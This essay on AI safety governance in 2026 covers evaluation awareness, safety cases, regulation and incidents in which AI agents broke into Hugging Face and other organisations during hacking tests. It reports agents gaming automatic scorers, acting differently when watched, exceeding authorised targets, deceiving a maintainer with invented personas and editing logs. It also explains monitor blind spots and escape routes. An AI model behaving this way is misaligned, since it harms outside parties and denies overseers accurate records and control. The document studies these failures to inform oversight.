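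Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, defining a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Their argument assumes that a serious failure is certain, that it will be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, and that safety measures will postpone it until AI is more powerful. If people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle because its conclusion is so implausible, but they find it surprisingly hard to refute. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't gradually become more dangerous.

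Safety measures might improve fast enough to prevent the failure. The philosophers answer that these measures rely on fallible people, and that perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, which doesn't need to be precise. Even if AI made people better at both protection and harm, harm might get ahead for long enough to cause the failure. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't make failure certain, particularly if the dangerous period is short.

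To test the argument, suppose AI development continues for ten years. A failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and a failure in any later year would kill twice as many as one the year before.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected deaths if the first failure ends development | Expected deaths if development always continues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.1 million |
| 10% | 445,000 | 1.0 million |
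| 1% | 94,000 | 102,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the first failure ends development, the philosophers are right about some safety measures. Reducing the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 10 percent makes the expected number of deaths almost nine times as high, because it mostly postpones the failure until AI is more dangerous. Even a 1 percent yearly chance leads to more expected deaths than a 50 percent chance, and only very good safety measures save lives. But if development continues after every failure, each improvement in safety saves lives, because an early disaster doesn't prevent later ones.

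The argument therefore depends on what people do after a disaster. To the objection that people would learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to every new climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI developers who caused a disaster would still have their chips and knowledge. Unless people stopped them or made AI safer, their next attempt would start from about the same height. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people would learn from failures fast enough to keep up with AI. If they are right, there is much less to gain from having a disaster early.

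The argument is more convincing for measures that only hide a fault. Suppose a test shows that an AI system is planning to deceive its developers, and they train it until the plans no longer appear in its written reasoning. If it still makes the plans, the developers will probably use it for more important work, and the next sign of trouble may come when it is much more powerful.

People also don't need 10,000 deaths to be warned. Wildavsky valued small mistakes because people could learn from them without much harm, and a deception that developers catch in a test does about as little harm as a mistake can. The philosophers' definition of failure excludes such cases, although they allow that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, can both prevent a fall and soften it. A monitor that detects and stops an AI system's attempt to deceive can do both, as long as the developers then look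 for the cause and don't simply train the system until the monitor stops raising alerts.

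## Can tests before release show how an AI system will behave in use?

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI system's capabilities and behaviour before its release, much like the early phases of a drug trial. If developers catch the system deceiving them during the evaluation, they can learn from it with little harm done. But the evaluation may miss the deception, because an AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

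### What evaluators test

In a capability test, evaluators find out what a system can do, such as breaking into a practice computer network. In a behavioural test, they look at what it tends to do, for instance whether it cheats when a task is too hard. In red-teaming, they test its safeguards by trying to get past them.

A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A system may know how to make a weapon but refuse to explain it until somebody rewords the request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

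AI companies still do much of this testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside evaluators check some of it, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the independent research organisation METR. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was not deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident in the results, so the outside check depended partly on trusting the company's answers.

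Companies often use a new system internally before they release it, so a test just before release may come after that use has begun. OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

### High scores and small effects

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's performance in tests and its effects in use. Evaluators often rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer using shortcuts, so its scores overstate what it can do. Others fail to detect harms. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, training language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly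 changed.

Many safety tests also consist of a single harmful request, which the model either refuses or answers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that such tests may not reveal much about real conversations. A user can gradually change the context until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start.

One of the most direct measurements of the gap comes from a biology laboratory. AI models had been beating experts on written tests about laboratory work, and people feared that the models could help amateurs make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models helped in practice. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.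 The trial used a virus not known to cause disease. About half the participants had only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core series of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences for assembling DNA, and a beginner may not notice the mistake.

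This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the two groups differ by one success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

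The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and AI models have improved a great deal since August 2025. The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores didn't give beginners a large advantage at that time, but a regulator can't use it to determine how much a beginner would gain from a model released this month.

### When a system recognises the test

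Most current models write out some of their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes remark that a scenario looks like a test. Evaluators count these remarks to measure evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic found significantly more such remarks in Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from near zero to almost American levels. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

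A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers can look for unspoken recognition in a model's internal activity. They found it in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's unofficial notes on Anthropic's findings.

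Many models behave differently when they recognise a test. Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and their colleagues gave ten older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that somebody might be monitoring them, Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. The models with the largest gaps often mentioned possible retraining as a reason to obey.

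In November 2026, peralice found a similar effect in a much newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Given a task that tempted it to cheat, the model did so in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

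If a model cheated at these two rates and recognised 80 percent of its tests, evaluators would measure a cheating rate of about 12 percent. That is roughly a third of the rate users would see if the model never suspected a test in real use. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the added line might have worked partly as a hint that somebody cared about cheating.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026. They compared a test of whether models heed warnings with similar real cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

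The models often noticed the test but misjudged its purpose. They succeeded in 61 percent of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about warnings, but in only 23 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a malicious instruction. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, if the error can go in either direction, evaluators can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the test result.

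More realistic tests would help, but they go out of date. OpenAI says each generation of models more easily detects made-up data and inconsistent responses, even in simulations based on real conversations.

### Tests that stop being informative

When several models score nearly full marks on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer shows which of them is more capable. METR measures a system's capability by the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

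Results become uncertain near the limit of a test. For example, if a test has only five very long tasks and a system completes them all, the system's true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as 55 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Evaluators can add more tasks, but that is slow, partly because somebody has to spend a week on a week-long task to time it.

Evaluators may also be losing access to a system's written reasoning, their best evidence of why it did something. GPT-6 Astra relies less on such reasoning than earlier models did. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitoring this reasoning has "no good substitute now". According to Forkast, Astra is easier to monitor from its actions alone than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This partly makes up for the loss, but an action often reveals a harmful plan only after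 the system has started to carry it out.

### When the test does the harm

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own over many steps. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's investigation, which UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* reproduces in part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked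 together for days to get the automatic scorer to accept it.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, they could reach the internet. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

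AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people online to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example so far of an AI agent persistently trying to deceive a real person without being instructed to.

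| Tester | Scale | Internet access | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack | Meant to be closed | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 runs | Meant to be closed, but open by mistake | Models broke into three organisations; 15 systems ran a harmful program |
| AISI | 10 of 122 runs | Open on purpose | AISI found no real-world harm |

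Nine of the ten AISI runs involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs with that model. This doesn't mean that Mythos 5 would do the same in a fifth of ordinary tasks, because the test was about hacking and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

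As with field trials of gene drives, the conditions that made AISI's test informative also made harm possible. A test without internet access would have been safer, but it would not have shown how an agent treats strangers online. Anthropic suggests that evaluators discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

Some of the agents were also wrong about whether they were in a test. Early in one of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its harmful program would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models in real use wrote that they were being tested in 5 to 24 percent of cases. A system that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks nothing is real will do real harm when it is mistaken. More realistic tests won't prevent this, because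 they make tests even harder to distinguish from the real world. Developers need systems that behave equally well in tests and in real use.

### Did people learn from the incidents?

These incidents could count as a success for trial and error, because people survived them, discovered them and corrected at least some of the causes. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. Both promised closer monitoring and stricter controls on their tests. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst.

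The models may have improved too. Drawing on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a new test that gives a model a very difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and Astra never did. Of the three Anthropic models that broke into real systems, only the newest stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

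A score of zero also calls for caution, because a model that never fails in 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent. Among 1,200 agents, that would be 36 failures. To be confident that failures happen less than once in 10,000 tasks, evaluators would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and the tasks would have to resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Forkast reports that in AISI's simulated environments, Astra did carry out attacks that involved malicious code and fake identities.

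People were also slow to notice these incidents and to learn from them. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Four days after OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, AISI's agents began to act out of bounds in a test with open internet access. AISI admits that it had judged this risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

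People could learn only because the agents left records they could read afterwards, although one AISI agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. On the first critical try, developers might not get the chance to read the records.

### Acting before or after proof

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the evidence is incomplete, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may adopt rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

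The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but AI also changes while people study it. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, the newest models in it were six months old. A government that waited for a larger trial would get more reliable results, but they would be about models that many people had stopped using.

Better tests may not remove the dilemma, because it is easier to find a fault than to show that there are none. In December 2026, OpenAI described AI auditors that use a lot of computing power to look for bad behaviour in other models. Infobae reports that the auditors found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way and fabricated records. But such audits can't show how often these faults occur in real use, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Current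 tests therefore can't give a regulator proof that a system is safe, but a regulator who waits for proof of harm may be waiting for an accident.

Several companies faced this choice in 2025, when they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. A later trial by Hong and colleagues suggested that models of that period were unlikely to help novices a great deal, so the safeguards may have prevented little harm while occasionally hindering legitimate biologists. They were still a reasonable choice, because nobody could have undone an epidemic and a company can quickly relax a filter that proves unnecessary.

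The case for waiting is stronger when a company wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anybody can run a copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. If a later test reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can fix the next version, but people will still be able to use the old one.

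## What must AI developers show before they train or release a model?

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations while developers were testing them. Most laws on advanced AI require little at that stage, because their main duties begin when a model goes on the market. Some companies now require staff to argue that a model is safe before its training may continue, but the companies themselves judge the argument.

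### Laws that begin at release

The European Union's AI Act has the heaviest penalties. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those that might cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, even if they learn this before training ends. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

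Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says that developers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The code of practice that accompanies the Act allows exceptions, for example when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers who sign the code promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set their own standard for acceptable risk.

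California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model (one of the most capable) by the time they release it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

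New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. An earlier version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. Illinois will require audits from 2028. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

| Rule | When the main duties apply | What the developer must show | Who checks | Penalty |
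|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At release and afterwards | That it has assessed and reduced serious risks | Outside experts and the Commission | Restricted access, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | At release, with regular reports on internal use | That it has a public safety plan and follows it | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
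| New York, from 2027 | At release | Much the same | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
| White House accord | Ongoing | That it has internal controls | An outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |

Neither California nor New York requires developers to convince anyone that their models are safe. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would probably comply. The fines are also small for large developers. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, $1 million is less than half an hour's turnover, while the largest European fine is €600 million. A bill in the US Senate would create a permanent AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The penalty for a violation that lasted a year could reach about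 $91 million.

### Does European law cover a test?

The Commission gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

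In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that officials had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, a duty to report incidents isn't enough, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

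It is also unclear whether the Act applied to the attacks. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests under real conditions. Some experts therefore think it didn't apply. A Commission official disagreed, saying it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act would cover an otherwise exempt test only after it had gone wrong, which is too late to prevent permanent damage.

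The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. But an investigation could increase tensions with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

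If developers told regulators about a large training run in advance, regulators could ask questions before it began. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what developers could disclose: the dates of the run, the computing power, the training data, the capabilities they expect and how they will monitor risks. The expected capabilities would be the least reliable item, since developers often find out what a model can do only by training it.

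### What companies promised

Companies' policies covered training before the law did. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause development if the safeguards for a threshold were not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all three company policies it compared.

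Anthropic dropped one of the best-known promises of this kind in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies on published safety goals and risk reports. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

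Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one get ahead. But if two companies are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, neither will pause. A close race is also when they are under the most pressure to hurry.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi praised the framework's first version for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

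The Critical level first mattered in practice with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then required its strictest security for all work with the model, and that many training and testing jobs stopped until engineers had moved them to safer systems. On 3 September, OpenAI began to release a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. The Critical level therefore changed the conditions for developing and releasing the model but did not stop either for long.

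OpenAI's safety decisions may go to its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said strong leaders for each risk now report to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new arrangement is weaker, which is a drawback of any check a company runs on itself.

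### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long relied on such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

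To build one, a developer starts with the claim it needs to defend, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". It breaks this into smaller claims that people can check:

1. The agents can't reach the internet.
2. If an agent does get out, a monitor will notice.
3. Staff can stop the agent before it does serious damage.

Each of these claims needs evidence. To test whether a model could break out, the developer might have other agents try. To test whether the monitor would catch an escape, the developer might stage some and count how many it catches. Somebody then has to look for ways the whole argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate.

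Suppose one task in 1,000 leads to an escape, and the monitor misses 5 percent of escapes. In 100,000 tasks there would be about 100 escapes, and the monitor would miss about five. But if half of the escapes used a flaw that also hid the agent from the monitor, it would miss about 53. The staged escapes might never reveal this, because the staff who staged them didn't know about the flaw. The layered safety arguments for particle colliders had the same weakness.

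The words "for a stated use" also matter. A case for training a model with no internet access gives almost no support for releasing it to a million customers, so each stage needs its own argument.

### Making the case before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Many agents learn to act on their own at this stage, and they may also learn to cheat. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

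This proposal would require staff to argue that training a model is safe before they begin, much as a drug company must justify a trial before giving volunteers the drug. Evaluators usually examine a model after training, when it may already have had many chances to misbehave.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes several specific checks in the guidelines. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. If new evidence undermines the case, such as a previously unknown security flaw, the developer should pause every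 run it affects.

The dissenting report is probably the best idea here. Adrian Kent wanted someone in this role for the collider at Brookhaven, but nobody had the job. The vetoes may be less useful than they sound, because everyone who holds one works for a company that loses money when training stops. OpenAI wants to reduce this conflict of interest by making the leader of each run responsible for its safety case and counting that in performance reviews.

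Other guidelines deal with models that recognise tests or hide their plans. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognise a test and set levels at which they would block the model. The automatic graders that assign rewards should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing such plans down. Developers should also store agents' records so that nobody can edit them.

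The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and more on the model's own good behaviour as it gives the model more access. This order is sensible, but the last stage then depends most on good behaviour, which is the property evaluators find hardest to measure.

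### When the evidence turned bad

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026.

| Company and time | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reach the internet | Work resumed piece by piece under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, by August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
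| OpenAI, by August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI did smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |
| Anthropic, from July | Cyber evaluations, and some riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |

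The pause OpenAI announced in August was the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

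The monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent might therefore keep going for about an hour. This is much better than the Hugging Face attack, which continued for days, but it could still be too long if an agent copies itself or breaks into other systems quickly. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay now comes from deciding whether to give the order.

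OpenAI's 11-day pause in training in September was useful because the company spent it looking for faults. The pause began after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way out that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors.

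Still, OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

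OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This decision is stronger evidence that bad test results can change a company's plans, since OpenAI made it in a competitive market and without waiting for an accident with that model.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives earlier in the year, months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release models on time. The company did not stop until another organisation was attacked, despite the warning from its own staff. The new rules for safety cases will be more useful if they change how the company responds to such warnings.

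### Who checks the argument

An outside check would help with this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to allow one. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, with some exceptions, including the design of its models. The article also says that OpenAI ran the trial with METR and Redwood, though METR said that OpenAI had removed some of the findings it could share.

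The same article reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers argue that staff must be free to work closely with outside experts, and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to do so. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

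Outsiders can't judge who is right about the firings. But the dispute shows a difficulty with safety cases. Companies often most want to hide from their rivals the same details an assessor most needs, such as whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

Governments could do the checking instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews one developer's proposals for regulation, points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so a government body might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The institute also thinks that liability for severe harm would give the other duties real consequences, but that the proposals leave most of the details to lawmakers. Economists found in their models that liability works poorly if developers sincerely believe their products are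 safe, and it can't work at all if nobody is left to sue.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, to coordinate how fast they advance, and to seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

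According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others, including 394 people at OpenAI, had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Wang guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier companies. Some of the rest may disagree with the petition, while others may never have seen it or may have feared for their jobs. It is still unusual for so many people to ask a government to slow down their own industry.

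The Trump administration and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, oppose a slowdown, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Trump has made American dominance in AI a priority and doesn't want to restrain it. Zuckerberg implied that companies don't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Other critics suspect the leading companies of using safety to control the market, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

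Safety rules could help large developers control the market. A rule that every developer must spend an extra 20 percent on monitoring, for example, would hurt a small company more than OpenAI. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rule only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train.

A company can delay a model without an agreement, as Zuckerberg rightly says and as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the delays that have ended lasted weeks, and a company may not be willing to wait a year while its rivals continue. Anthropic dropped its pledge for roughly this reason. The objection that rivals will continue is stronger when the rivals are other countries. An agreement between countries would need enforcement if being first were worth a lot, as in the earlier example.

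Some of those who want a slower pace would also set a limit in advance. OpenAI says developers should not let AI improve itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This is close to the argument that humanity gets only one try, because OpenAI wants the decision to come before the attempt. But it has not said what evidence would show that this was safe, and without a standard a company could change the limit whenever it felt ready.

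### If prevention fails

Nearly all of these rules are meant to prevent accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies and governments have neglected planning how they would respond together if an accident happened anyway. Even safeguards that work 99 percent of the time would probably fail at least once in 100 dangerous situations, since the chance of 100 successes in a row is about 37 percent.

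Mengesha thinks this neglect comes from incentives. A company that prepares for a crisis pays for it alone, while everyone benefits. It may also be reluctant to publish its plans, because that would limit its freedom later. Other fields have dealt with this by agreeing on procedures beforehand. For example, the International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear authorities share a scale for describing accidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency.

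Mengesha proposes a public registry of AI response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might also put up money that they would lose if the trigger occurred and they didn't act.

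This could have helped in the summer of 2026. If the UK's AI Security Institute had filed a plan to suspend tests with open internet access whenever a developer reported an escape, OpenAI's disclosure would have triggered the suspension, and the institute's agents might never have contacted strangers online.

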